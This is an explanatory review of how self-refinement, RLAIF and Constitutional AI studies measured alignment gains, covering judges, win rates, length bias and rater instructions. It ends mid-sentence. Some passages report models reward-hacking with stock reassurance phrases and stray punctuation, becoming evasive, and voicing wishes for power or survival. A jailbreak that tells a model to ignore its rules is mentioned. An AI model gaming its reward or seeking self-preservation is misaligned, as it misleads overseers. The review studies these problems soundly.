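# How self-refinement and self-rewarding research measured its own alignment gains

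## How the methods work and how a gain is measured

Large language models produce text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. Developers first pretrain a model on a very large body of text, then train it further to answer requests helpfully and decline dangerous ones. This later stage, often called alignment, has relied heavily on people to write example answers or choose between two of the model's answers. Since 2022, several research groups have tried to have models do part of this work. In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own output, and developers may then train it on the result. In self-rewarding training, a model scores its own outputs, and developers then train it on those scores.

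Papers on these methods mostly report that the model became more helpful, less harmful or better at following instructions. These qualities have no natural unit, so a person or a model has to judge them. During training, a training judge decides what the model is rewarded for. Afterwards, an evaluating judge compares the new model with an old one, and this comparison produces the number in the abstract. One model can do both jobs. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used OpenAI's GPT-4 to write, criticise and rewrite answers in some runs, and on several tasks it also used GPT-4 to supply the preference scores. A gain measured that way may be real, but it could also reflect only GPT-4's bias towards its own edits.

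### From human labels to a model's own scores

Most of these methods modify reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* breaks into three steps. The first is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which developers train the pretrained model on example answers until it reliably responds to questions. Many papers use a model trained only this far as their comparison, called the SFT baseline. Next, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a preference model (also called a reward model) on their choices to score any response. Finally, the language model generates answers, the preference model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

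*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how the AI company Anthropic collected such choices. Crowdworkers chatted with a model, saw two candidate replies at each turn, and picked the more helpful one or, when they were trying to provoke bad behaviour, the more harmful one. The preference model turns these picks into scores. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so a score has no meaning by itself.

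A preference model only approximates what people want, and training tends to amplify its errors. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that good average accuracy on the collected pairs does not guarantee accuracy on the unusual answers that training will push the model towards. Reward hacking occurs when training raises the judge's score without raising the quality that the score should track. The usual defence is a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model.

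Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a separate preference model. It trains the language model directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the starting model as the reference. Neither RLHF nor DPO depends on who labelled the pairs, so a model can easily take over the labelling.

Run-time self-refinement involves no training. Madaan and colleagues prompt one model three times, first for an answer, then for feedback on that answer, and then for a rewrite. In one example, the first answer is a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N in a loop. The feedback is that the loop is slow and could be replaced with the formula n(n+1)/2, and the rewrite uses that formula. The cycle runs at most four times, and the improvement applies only to that answer.

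Critique and revision can also produce training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) began with a model trained only to be helpful and gave it prompts that crowdworkers had written to elicit harmful replies, such as a request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. The model complied, and the researchers then used one fixed instruction to have it identify what was harmful in its reply and another to have it rewrite the reply to remove the harm. They repeated this with principles drawn at random from a short written list, the "constitution", and then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final revisions.

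The same paper introduced the term RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, for its second stage. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a model picks the one that better fits a principle. Those picks train a preference model, and the rest proceeds as in RLHF. Anthropic used model labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, a Google study, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) based each label on the probabilities that the labelling model assigned to "1" and "2" as the better answer, so a label could be 60/40 instead of all or nothing. They asked about each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position. In a variant, they dropped the preference model and had the labelling model grade each answer from 1 to 10 during training. For one task, the grader and the model at the start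 of training were the same checkpoint (saved state of a model).

Self-rewarding training goes furthest, since the model being trained also grades the answers it is trained on. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) first trained Meta's Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to grade. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded each answer out of five, three times. The answers with the highest and lowest average grades formed a pair for DPO, and the resulting model repeated the process. The grader therefore changes with every round, whereas an ordinary preference model stays frozen during training. The grading still depends partly on human judgment, because the researchers kept a grading example only if its scores ranked the answers as people had.

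### Who does the rating

Raters differ in how independent they are of the model under test and of the people who built it. The trained model itself is the least independent. If it has learned to overvalue some feature of its answers, it will also grade answers with that feature too highly. A same-family judge, built from the same base model or model series, is only slightly more independent, because it has probably absorbed much of the same text and many of the same habits. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own or its family's outputs higher than their quality warrants.

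An unrelated model is a better judge, but it counts as held-out only if it played no part in training, including choosing which checkpoint to keep. Yuan and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude 2 for this, so Claude 2 could not serve as a held-out judge of the final model, even though it supplied no rewards.

People can also compare the outputs. In an author rating, the paper's own authors do this. They share no training data with the model, but they hope for a particular result and may recognise their own system's style even when the labels are hidden. Paid raters have the least stake in the outcome, although the researchers still write their instructions.

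This is an ordering by independence, and an independent rater can be a poor one. On about 320 examples, Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web addresses that did not work. By contrast, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Human ratings are still useful because, by Lambert's rule of thumb, human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but more bias. Collecting more comparisons averages out noise but does not remove a bias shared by the training judge and the evaluating judge.

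Fixed-answer tests, such as maths problems and programs run against checks, are separate from this ordering because nobody has to judge quality. This matters because model judges can get such questions wrong. Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4 to judge answers to ten maths problems, showing the answers in both orders, and it accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials. When it also had a reference solution, it did so in 3 of 20.

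Standard knowledge tests cover only part of what users value in a model. The same researchers observed that these tests could not effectively separate chat-trained models from their base models, although users strongly preferred the chat-trained ones. A flat score on a maths test therefore does not refute a claimed gain in helpfulness. A rising score also needs checking, because test questions leak into training data. Lambert cites the finding that UltraFeedback, a popular set of AI-labelled preferences, overlaps with TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness.

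### Win rates, ties and Elo points

Most of the headline numbers are win rates, the share of paired comparisons in which one model's output is preferred. Researchers can legitimately count a tie as half a win or drop it, and the choice can change the win rate a lot. Suppose a new model is compared with its SFT baseline on 100 prompts and records 50 wins, 15 losses and 35 ties. Counting each tie as half a win gives a win rate of (50 + 17.5)/100, or 67.5%. Dropping the ties gives 50/65, or 77%.

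Papers handle ties differently. Lee and colleagues had people rank answers with no ties allowed, which tends to split near-ties evenly and pull the win rate towards 50%. Yuan and colleagues showed GPT-4 each pair in both orders, called it a tie if the verdicts disagreed, and reported wins and losses separately. Under that rule, some ties reflect the judge's inconsistency more than the quality of the answers. When Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers, swapping the order changed its verdict in about a third of cases.

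Some papers convert win rates into Elo scores, a rating system from chess. If one model leads another by d points, its expected win rate is

P = 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)).

An Elo lead of 100 points means a 64% win rate, and a lead of 200 means 76%. As with preference-model scores, only differences matter. In the example above, 67.5% corresponds to a lead of about 127 points and 77% to about 209, so the handling of ties alone changes the lead by about 80 points.

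Chance also affects the measured win rate. For n independent comparisons with a true win rate p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), and a 95% margin is roughly 1.96 times that. With 50 comparisons between equally good models, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25/50) = 0.139, or about 14 percentage points either way. One of two identical models could therefore easily win 60% of the comparisons, and a 100-point Elo lead is about the smallest that 50 comparisons can detect. Halving the margin takes four times as many comparisons. With the 256 test prompts in Yuan and colleagues' head-to-head comparisons, the margin is about 6 points.

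### AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard

Between 2023 and 2025, three public benchmarks were the standard measures of these alignment gains, and all three used a model as the judge.

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Judge | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 805 single instructions | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw or length-controlled |
| MT-Bench | 80 two-turn questions | None, when the judge grades single answers | GPT-4 | Average grade out of 10 |
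| Arena-Hard-Auto | 500 difficult user queries | An early GPT-4 version | GPT-4 Turbo or Gemini 1.5 Pro | Win rate with a confidence interval |

AlpacaEval's judge gives a probability that the tested model's answer is the better one, and the win rate is the average of those probabilities. The benchmark's main weakness was that longer answers tended to score higher. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-4 Turbo with its own standard answers, changing only the prompt and doing no training. Its win rate was 22.9% when they told it to be concise and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible. If a method also lengthens answers, its AlpacaEval gain is therefore hard to interpret unless the win rate is corrected for length.

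The remedy is a regression that predicts the judge's verdict from which model wrote the answer, how its length differs from the opponent's, and how hard the instruction is. Setting the length difference to zero gives the length-controlled win rate, which estimates what the win rate would have been if the answers were equally long. With this correction, the same instructions to be brief or detailed moved the score only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with the model ranking on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The method corrects only for length, so other biases, such as a judge's preference for lists, can still affect the score.

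MT-Bench has ten questions, each with a follow-up, in each of eight categories, including writing, reasoning and coding. Zheng and colleagues, who built it, warned that grading answers one at a time may miss small differences between them and that the grades may shift if the judge model changes.

In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) built Arena-Hard-Auto by filtering 200,000 Chatbot Arena queries down to 500 demanding ones. The judge sees each pair of answers in both orders, which yields 1,000 verdicts, though the two verdicts on a pair are hardly independent evidence. They also measured how often a benchmark separates two models, meaning that the models' confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading models, Arena-Hard-Auto separated 87.4% of pairs, length-controlled AlpacaEval 83.2% and MT-Bench 22.6%. This figure is arguably more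 useful for self-improvement research than a correlation with Chatbot Arena, because a benchmark can rank 20 very different models correctly and still be unable to separate two successive checkpoints of one model, which is the comparison these papers usually need.

By 2026 the field had shifted its attention to other tests. Lambert places all three benchmarks in an "early chat-phase" of evaluation, since overtaken by tests of reasoning, software engineering and tool use. AlpacaEval is still in use. Liu and colleagues list it among current protocols, along with MT-Bench-101, a later and more fine-grained multi-turn benchmark, but their examples do not include the original MT-Bench or Arena-Hard. Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, still collects human votes.

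## Crowdworker comparisons in Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI appeared in December 2022, before any of those benchmarks existed. Its main result came from paid crowdworkers, who chatted with two models at a time and rated the model trained on AI harmlessness labels as less harmful than one trained on human labels. This evidence is strong in that the raters were independent, but the comparison model weakens it. Anthropic trained that model on labels collected under one instruction, then had people rate it under another.

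### Which labels came from people

Bai and colleagues gave their helpful-only model 182,831 prompts meant to draw out harmful replies. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these, and a pretrained model produced the other 140,335 by imitating examples. The model criticised and rewrote each answer four times, under a constitution of 16 principles. The paper's overview describes fine-tuning on the final rewrites only, but its methods section includes those from every round. The researchers also added the helpful model's ordinary answers to 135,296 harmless requests to the training data, to keep the new, supervised model useful.

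A separate feedback model, usually a pretrained one with no chat training, then chose between the supervised model's two answers to each harmful prompt. Its labels were probabilities, like those Lee and colleagues later used. In a variant, the helpful model reasoned step by step before choosing, which nearly always made it very confident in one option. Training on such confident labels led to more extreme answers, so the researchers limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%.

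Constitutional AI used 182,831 harmlessness comparisons labelled by a model and 135,296 helpfulness comparisons labelled by people. The preference model learned from both sets, so about 43% of its labels were human. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and nearly a quarter of the harmful prompts. The model that criticised its own responses had already been trained to follow instructions using human preferences. The experiment therefore tests only whether a developer can drop human labels for harm while keeping them for everything else.

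The human-feedback models in the comparison used the same reinforcement learning prompts and settings as the constitutional models. However, they started from a plain pretrained model, while the constitutional models started from the supervised one.

### Four measurements

The main measurement came from crowdworkers, who wrote the human side of a conversation, received a reply from each of two models at every turn, and picked one. The researchers used 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness to fit Elo scores for 24 snapshots of models that differed in kind, size and stage of training. The final constitutional models scored higher on harmlessness than both the supervised model and the RLHF baseline trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, with little loss of helpfulness. The step-by-step variant was slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than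 the plain one.

If the harmlessness comparisons were spread evenly, each snapshot appeared in about 680, which gives a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points, or 26 Elo points. The real margin is wider because one worker makes several choices in the same conversation, and those choices are not independent. The data are therefore enough to establish a large gap between two models, but they are less reliable for ranking models with similar scores, such as the two constitutional variants.

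The researchers scored the first answer and each of the four rewrites using a preference model with 52 billion parameters, trained only on human choices. The harmlessness score rose with every rewrite and the helpfulness score fell. A third score, from a preference model trained on both kinds of label, also rose. The authors warn that such scores become less reliable at high values. Helpfulness was almost certain to fall, because the prompts asked for harmful things and a model that scores only helpfulness rates compliant answers higher. The scores are also only partly independent, since the labels came from people but the scoring model belongs to the same series as the model that wrote the answers.

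The researchers' third measurement was an absolute harmfulness score from 0 to 4, based on *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022). In that project, 324 crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts to get Anthropic's models to misbehave, and rated their own success from 0 to 4 after each conversation. Bai and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to predict this rating from the conversation, then applied it to 256 answers to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. By this score, the helpful-only model grew more harmful during training, while the human-feedback baseline and both constitutional models grew less harmful.

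The more than 16,000 answers per snapshot cover only 64 prompts, and people often disagreed about the kind of rating that the score predicts. Ganguli and colleagues had three other workers re-rate 1,000 of the conversations. Agreement among the four raters, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Reducing the scale to success or failure raised it only to 0.49. About 50 of the workers produced about 80% of the attacks. The researchers were also not sure that workers had the expertise to judge some answers, such as whether instructions for a bomb were any good. Bai and colleagues caution that the score may be poorly calibrated, because workers apply the scale differently.

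The last measurement tested the labeller instead of the finished assistant. The researchers used 438 conversations, each ending in a better and a worse answer, and checked how often a model picked the better one. An earlier project supplied 221 of these. Models already chose correctly on well over 90% of that set, so the researchers wrote 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. Larger pretrained models did better, and with step-by-step reasoning they approached the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels. This is reasonable evidence that a model can supply usable labels. However, the researchers themselves decided which answers were better, and in some of the new conversations the worse answer is an evasive one. That probably lowered the human-trained preference model's score, because the labels it learned from had rewarded evasion.

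### The change in rating instructions

Workers had produced the older harmlessness labels by picking the more harmful of two replies, and they hardly ever picked an evasive one like "I can't answer that". Preference models trained on these choices learned to score evasive replies as harmless, and the assistants trained with those models became evasive. In the earlier RLHF paper, Bai and colleagues already suspected that choosing the worse reply was a poor way to teach good behaviour, and recommended that other researchers ask workers for the better one.

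Anthropic wanted the Constitutional AI assistant to engage with harmful requests and explain its objections. For the new comparisons, Anthropic told raters to prefer a thoughtful reply to an evasive one when the two were equally harmless. But the human-feedback baseline had been trained on older labels that rewarded the evasiveness these raters were told to mark down.

The instruction to break ties against evasive replies can have a large effect when most replies are harmless. Suppose two models do the same amount of harm, and that in 40 of 100 comparisons both replies are harmless but only the baseline's is evasive. The baseline loses those 40 and splits the other 60, so it wins 30% overall and trails by about 147 Elo points on "harmlessness" despite being no more harmful.

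Bai and colleagues disclose all of this. They report that the baseline's harmlessness Elo fell later in training, and they suspect that it was becoming more evasive. They also found a much smaller gap between the helpful-only model and the baseline than in their earlier paper, and they attribute this to the new instruction, which helped the helpful-only model and hurt the baseline. In their introduction, they describe the losing models as trained on "previously collected" human labels, which is accurate but easy to miss. In their list of contributions, they say only that AI labels equalled or exceeded human feedback.

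The paper's predicted harmfulness score, which involved no rule about evasion, supports this account. By that score, the baseline kept getting less harmful throughout training, while the raters' comparisons moved in the opposite direction. One would expect this if the raters were increasingly penalising evasiveness rather than harm.

The pool of raters had changed too. Workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and Upwork supplied the old labels, and about 20 of them had at one stage produced roughly 80% of the data. Workers from Surge AI, a data-labelling company, did the new comparisons. The baseline was therefore trained on the preferences of one fairly small group and judged by another. It is hard to say which way this affected the result, and it probably mattered less than the instruction.

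The source of the labels and the behaviour they rewarded changed together, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. This most weakens the claim that a model's harmlessness labels are at least as good as human ones. A fair test would have collected new human labels under the new instruction and retrained the baseline on them, but Anthropic applied the new instruction only to the comparison tests. Google's later RLAIF study compared model and human labels more directly.

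The gain over the supervised model still holds, because neither model had learned from the old harmlessness labels and the same raters judged both. It is also still true that people preferred the new assistant when they applied the standard Anthropic now wanted. The mismatch illustrates one of the paper's arguments for the method. After changing its mind about evasion, Anthropic could rewrite a few principles and generate new labels instead of relying on human labels that reflected the old preference.

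### Weak critiques and stock phrases

Constitutional AI tested whether a model needs to critique its own answer before rewriting it, by telling the model to rewrite the answer directly. With small models, rewrites that followed a critique got better harmlessness scores from the 52B preference model, but with large models the critique made no noticeable difference.

The critiques were also often wrong or overstated. In one example, someone asks how to steal from a grocery store, and the first rewrite advises against theft and mentions food banks. In the next critique, the model calls this answer perfect, but it rewrites it anyway. By the fourth round, it objects that talk of illegality may be too intense for young children, although the request never mentioned any. The first rewrite had already removed most of the harm, and the later ones changed little. For large models, most of the measured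 gain seems to come from the instruction to rewrite. Constitutional AI kept the critiques because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect.

Models trained too long with reinforcement learning became too harsh with people who made harmful requests, or added stock reassurance to most of their replies, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". This is reward hacking, since the phrases presumably raised the preference model's score without helping the user. The researchers noticed this by reading samples, and the paper gives no figure for how often it happened. They tried rewording the principles to discourage accusatory answers, using many principles instead of one, and training on probabilities instead of all-or-nothing labels. Their evidence that these changes helped was mostly their own impression of the outputs.

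### A constitution with one idea

A year later, Anthropic tested how short the list of principles could be. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, replaced the list with variations on a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". They trained three 175B models from the same partly trained helpful model. The first used labels based on the original constitution plus human helpfulness labels. The second kept the human helpfulness labels but replaced the constitution-based labels with "good for humanity" labels. The third used only the "good for humanity" labels, so its preference model was trained without human labels.

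Crowdworkers rated the second model about as helpful as the first and nearly as harmless. The third became steadily less helpful during training. Its harmlessness rating eventually dropped too, because it had become evasive and the workers again had instructions to penalize evasion. The predicted 0-to-4 score gave the reverse order, with the third model least harmful and the first most harmful. Kundu and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to evasiveness and conclude that the two measurements capture different notions of harm.

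The order of the models flipped between the two measurements even though the models were the same, which is the clearest evidence of how much the instruction matters. It shows that an Elo score for "harmlessness" under this rule partly measures willingness to engage, and the score should be labeled accordingly. It does not prove that the instruction decided the 2022 comparison, where the constitutional models also did well on the predicted score.

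The study also tested whether the new principle stopped models from expressing a wish for power, survival or self-replication, among other traits, but this evidence is weaker. The researchers chose 65 questions that their fully trained helpful-only model had repeatedly answered badly, which guaranteed that model a poor result. Another 175B preference model from the same family, trained on AI labels to penalise these traits, scored the answers. Both "good for humanity" models scored much better than the model trained on the original constitution, but the test was narrow, and the prompts used to produce their training labels had targeted these traits while the original constitution's prompts had not.

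A more persuasive test compared the preference models with human judgment. It used 500 pairs of replies for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on which reply was more harmful. The "good for humanity" preference model matched the workers more often than a preference model trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness did. Requiring four people to agree removes most of the noise in human ratings, but it also excludes disputed cases, where a labeller's bias would matter most.

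### A constitution from the public

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) changed who wrote the principles. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked 1,002 US adults to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. The researchers turned the most widely supported statements into a "Public" constitution and trained one model on it. They trained a second model on the "Standard" constitution that Anthropic was using for its Claude models. Everything else was identical, including the human helpfulness labels, so this comparison avoids the problem of mismatched labels.

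Raters from Surge AI compared these two models and a released model, Claude Instant 1.2, making 500 comparisons for each pair. The Elo scores were as follows, with Claude Instant set to zero.

| | Public model | Standard model |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
| Harmlessness | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

The largest gap is 22 points, which corresponds to winning about 53% of comparisons. Huang and colleagues call it "only just statistically significant", but even that may be an overstatement. The win rate is 3.2 percentage points above 50%, and the margin of error with 500 comparisons is about 4.4 percentage points, or about 3.6 with the indirect evidence from the third model included. The direction is also slightly uncertain, because they label this row "Harmfulness" in their table but call it harmlessness in the text. Their overall conclusion that people noticed little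 difference between the models is sensible.

The two models did differ on BBQ, a test with fixed answers that checks whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question leaves out the relevant facts. The Public model showed less bias in all nine categories. The models scored about the same on general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). A broad question about which reply is more helpful or less harmful can evidently miss a specific change such as reduced bias. The experiment also has no comparison model trained without a constitution, so it provides evidence about the choice of principles but not about whether Constitutional AI works.

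### Re-runs on open models

Anthropic designed, ran and reported all of these human comparisons, alone or with a partner. Outside researchers have since tried parts of the method on much smaller open-weight models. Hugging Face's *Constitutional AI with Open LLMs* (2024) used Mistral 7B, and Zhang's *Constitution or Collapse?* (2025) used Llama 3-8B. Chacón Menke and Tan's *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?* (2025) tested only critique and rewriting, without training, on four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. None of the three used paid human raters.

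| Re-run | Source of preference pairs | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Rewrite preferred to original automatically | MT-Bench: about 6.25 to 6.38 with a small share of constitutional data | Authors' own count on 10 prompts: 5 safe answers for the baseline, 10 for the new model |
| Zhang | GPT-4o | MT-Bench: 6.05 to 5.46 | Attack success: 71% to 42%, rater not named |
| Chacón Menke and Tan | None | Not measured | Harmful answers by an automatic classifier: 46.7% to 8.9% in the best case, 81.1% to 56.7% in the worst |

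Hugging Face titled its safety check a "vibes based evaluation". The baseline answered 5 of the 10 prompts safely, and the constitutional model answered all 10 safely. When the researchers added a well-known jailbreak, a prompt that tells the model to ignore its rules, the baseline's count fell to 1 and the constitutional model's to 5. These differences are large, but they come from only ten prompts, judged by people who had built the model. The small rise on MT-Bench may have little to do with the constitution. A stronger chat model, Mistral 7B Instruct, wrote the rewrites, and the researchers think their model probably inherited some of its helpfulness.

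In Zhang, by contrast, helpfulness fell. About four-fifths of the loss came in the second turn of the MT-Bench conversations, where the score fell from 5.28 to 4.28. The final model had also begun to collapse into repetition, ending its answers with endless good wishes and smiley faces. Zhang traced this to repeated emojis in the model's own rewrites, which the small model had copied. The training data in both constitutional stages also came from harmful questions, whereas Anthropic had mixed in helpfulness data throughout. This difference alone could explain part of the drop.

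Zhang concludes that self-improvement may emerge only in larger models, but one failed run on one small model is weak evidence for that. The run was also not pure self-improvement, because GPT-4o, a much stronger model, chose the preferred answers. The judging is not very independent either, since GPT-4, the usual MT-Bench judge, comes from the same company and model series as GPT-4o.

Zhang's follow-up, *Collapse-Resistant Constitutional AI for Small Language Models through Synthetic Revision Filtering*, used GPT-4o-mini to remove repeated phrases and emojis from the data before training. Training then ran smoothly, and the model's agreement with GPT-4o's preferences rose from 32% to 68%. That figure measures how well the model learned its training labels. Zhang had prepared tests of helpfulness, safety and repetition but had not yet run them, so the claim that cleaning the data prevents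 the collapse has not yet been tested directly on the model's answers.

Chacón Menke and Tan used versions of the models that other developers had modified to remove the tendency to refuse, so that existing safety training would not mask the effect. They ran 90 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test prompts, and used its automatic classifier to mark each answer as harmful or not. The share of harmful answers fell from 46.7% to 8.9% for a version of DeepSeek-R1 built on Llama, from 70.0% to 18.9% for Llama 3.1, from 58.9% to 26.7% for Gemma 2, and from 81.1% to 56.7% for Qwen2.5. With 90 prompts, chance alone would not produce drops this large.

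The failures are relevant to Anthropic's finding that critiques matter more for small models. In a later version of the paper, Chacón Menke and Tan report that Gemma's and Qwen's critiques of their own answers often missed the harm, and that some even suggested ways to improve a harmful answer. Llama 3.1's critiques tended to identify the problem, but its revisions then added a warning and left the harmful content in place. Weak critiques therefore seem to limit how much rewriting can help. The experiment did not test rewriting without a critique, so it cannot measure how much the critiques contributed. The rewriting prompt also told the models to refuse harmful requests, and the study did not check whether they had started refusing harmless ones.

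The choice of classifier could also shift these percentages. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) applied eight automatic evaluators to the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under attack, and the measured success rate ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. Human labellers had found 48 successful attacks, of which the HarmBench classifier missed 21, and it wrongly counted 6 other answers as successes. If the classifier missed harmful rewrites at a similar rate and flagged no harmless ones, the true figure for the best model in the re-run would be about 16% instead of 8.9%, still a large improvement on its starting rate.

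## Human raters in the comparison of AI feedback with human feedback

Google's RLAIF study comes much closer than Constitutional AI to changing only the source of the labels. Lee and colleagues took pairs of answers that people had already compared, had a model compare the same pairs, and trained one assistant on each set of labels. The labelling model came from the same family as the assistants, so family bias could affect what they learned, but only humans rated the results.

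The raters liked the assistants trained with AI feedback about as much as those trained with human feedback, and that finding is well supported. The improvement of both over the SFT baseline is harder to interpret, partly because they wrote longer answers and the baseline may have been weak.

### The same pairs with two sets of labels

The study covered summarising Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. The human labels for summaries came from an OpenAI dataset of 92,000 comparisons, and those for dialogue came from Anthropic's earlier RLHF project, with more than 40,000 training examples per task. The labelling model was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model that could follow instructions but had not been through reinforcement learning. The assistants were all PaLM 2 XS, a much smaller model in the same series.

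The RLAIF side still used human labels. For each task, the researchers picked the labelling prompt whose labels best matched a sample of human choices. For summaries, they also started the two preference models from different checkpoints, using whichever gave better predictions of human choices. A developer with no human labels could not have made these decisions the same way. The researchers picked each assistant's final checkpoint using a model's verdicts and their own reading of a dozen examples. They did this for both RLHF and RLAIF, so it should not have favoured either.

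For summaries and helpful dialogue, the raters saw a post or conversation with several models' answers and ranked the answers from best to worst, with no ties. For harmless dialogue, they marked each answer as harmless or harmful, because many answers were equally safe and hard to rank. The researchers collected about 2,000 sets of answers, roughly 6,000 answers in all, and three people rated each set, for a total of about 18,000 ratings. Kendall's W, which measures agreement among the raters' rankings and equals 1 when they are identical, was between 0.6 and 0.7. Lee and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

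The paper doesn't report how many sets were rated for each comparison, but the 2,000 sets covered at least six experiments, or roughly 330 sets each if spread evenly. The margin of error on a win rate near 50% would then be between 3 and 5 percentage points, depending on how much independent information the three ratings of each set add. What appears to be the same RLAIF summariser beat the baseline 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in a later one, which is another sign of noise.

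### Win rates before and after correcting for length

In the table, "same-size" means PaLM 2 XS supplied the labels, and "direct" means it graded answers during training, with no preference model in between.

| Comparison | Summaries | Summaries, length-corrected | Helpful dialogue | Helpful dialogue, length-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLAIF against SFT | 71% | 59% | 63% | 61% |
| RLHF against SFT | 73% | 61% | 64% | 61% |
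| RLAIF against RLHF | 50% | 47% | 52% | 50% |
| Same-size RLAIF against SFT | 68% | 59% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Direct RLAIF against SFT | 74% | 65% | 66% | Not reported |

The head-to-head results are the most informative because both assistants started from the same SFT model and wrote answers of similar length. The results of 50% and 52% rule out a large advantage for either kind of label, but an advantage of a few points is still possible.

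RLAIF's gain over SFT on summaries depends heavily on length. RLAIF summaries averaged 164 characters and RLHF summaries 161, against 132 for SFT. Lee and colleagues corrected for this with a regression like AlpacaEval's, fitted to the raters' choices. The correction lowered RLAIF's win rate over SFT from 71% to 59% on summaries, but only from 63% to 61% on helpful dialogue. It may go too far, since a longer summary can be better because it covers more of the post. Lee and colleagues call the correction imperfect and suggest training all the models to write at similar lengths instead.

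The RLAIF paper also tested a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, but set it aside because neither RLHF nor RLAIF improved meaningfully over SFT after the length correction. That both failed fits the claim that human and AI labels are equivalent. But it also means that the headline gains come from the datasets where training worked, which the abstract does not mention.

The raters also saw edited versions of the summaries. Both trained models had learned to end summaries with stray full stops and spaces. The researchers suspected this was reward hacking and removed the stray characters by program before the rating. This is reasonable for comparing content, but it hides a small fault that training introduced.

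On harmless dialogue, raters marked 88% of the RLAIF model's answers as harmless, compared with 76% for RLHF and 64% for SFT. Correcting for length changed these rates to 91%, 78% and 64%, which widened the gaps slightly. The human labels were Anthropic's older ones, which rewarded evasive answers and so put the baseline in Constitutional AI at a disadvantage. Google's raters judged only harm, so evasiveness did not count against the RLHF model, but it still scored lower than the RLAIF model.

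A model that refused every request would have a harmless rate of 100%. Lee and colleagues report only this rate for these models, so the result does not show whether the RLAIF model stayed useful.

### A labeller no larger than the model it trains

PaLM 2 L is much bigger than the assistants it helped train, so the main result could come from a strong model teaching a weak one. The researchers therefore repeated the summary experiment with PaLM 2 XS as the labeller. Raters preferred the resulting summaries over the baseline's in 68% of comparisons, which was not statistically significantly different from the 71% with the large labeller. This is not quite self-improvement, because the labeller was a general instruction-following version of PaLM 2 XS, while the assistant started from a version fine-tuned on Reddit summaries.

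The direct version on helpful dialogue is a stricter test. The grader was the assistant's own starting checkpoint and stayed fixed during training. The reward was the average of the possible grades, weighted by the probability the grader gave to each. Raters who had no part in the training preferred the trained assistant to the starting checkpoint 66% of the time, so the model had improved by learning from its own grades. No length correction was published for this figure, though the correction made little difference to the other results on helpful dialogue.

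For summaries, the direct method also beat same-size RLAIF head-to-head, 60% to 40%, or 56% to 44% after the length correction. Lee and colleagues suggest this is because a preference model copies the labeller's judgment imperfectly and becomes less reliable as training changes the assistant's answers. A model that grades each new answer directly avoids both problems, although it can still misjudge some answers in ways the assistant learns to exploit.

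### How a labeller with 63% agreement can help

The small labeller's success is surprising because it often disagreed with people. On summaries, PaLM 2 L chose the same answer as the human labeller 78.0% of the time, PaLM 2 S 73.8%, and PaLM 2 XS, the smallest, 62.7%. Guessing would give 50%. Lee and colleagues compare the 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other on this dataset 73–77% of the time. This comparison favours the model because they tested it only on pairs where the human labeller had been confident.

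A noisy labeller can still teach the right lesson if its errors are random. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, and the labeller reverses their choice at random with probability e. Its labels then favour A with probability

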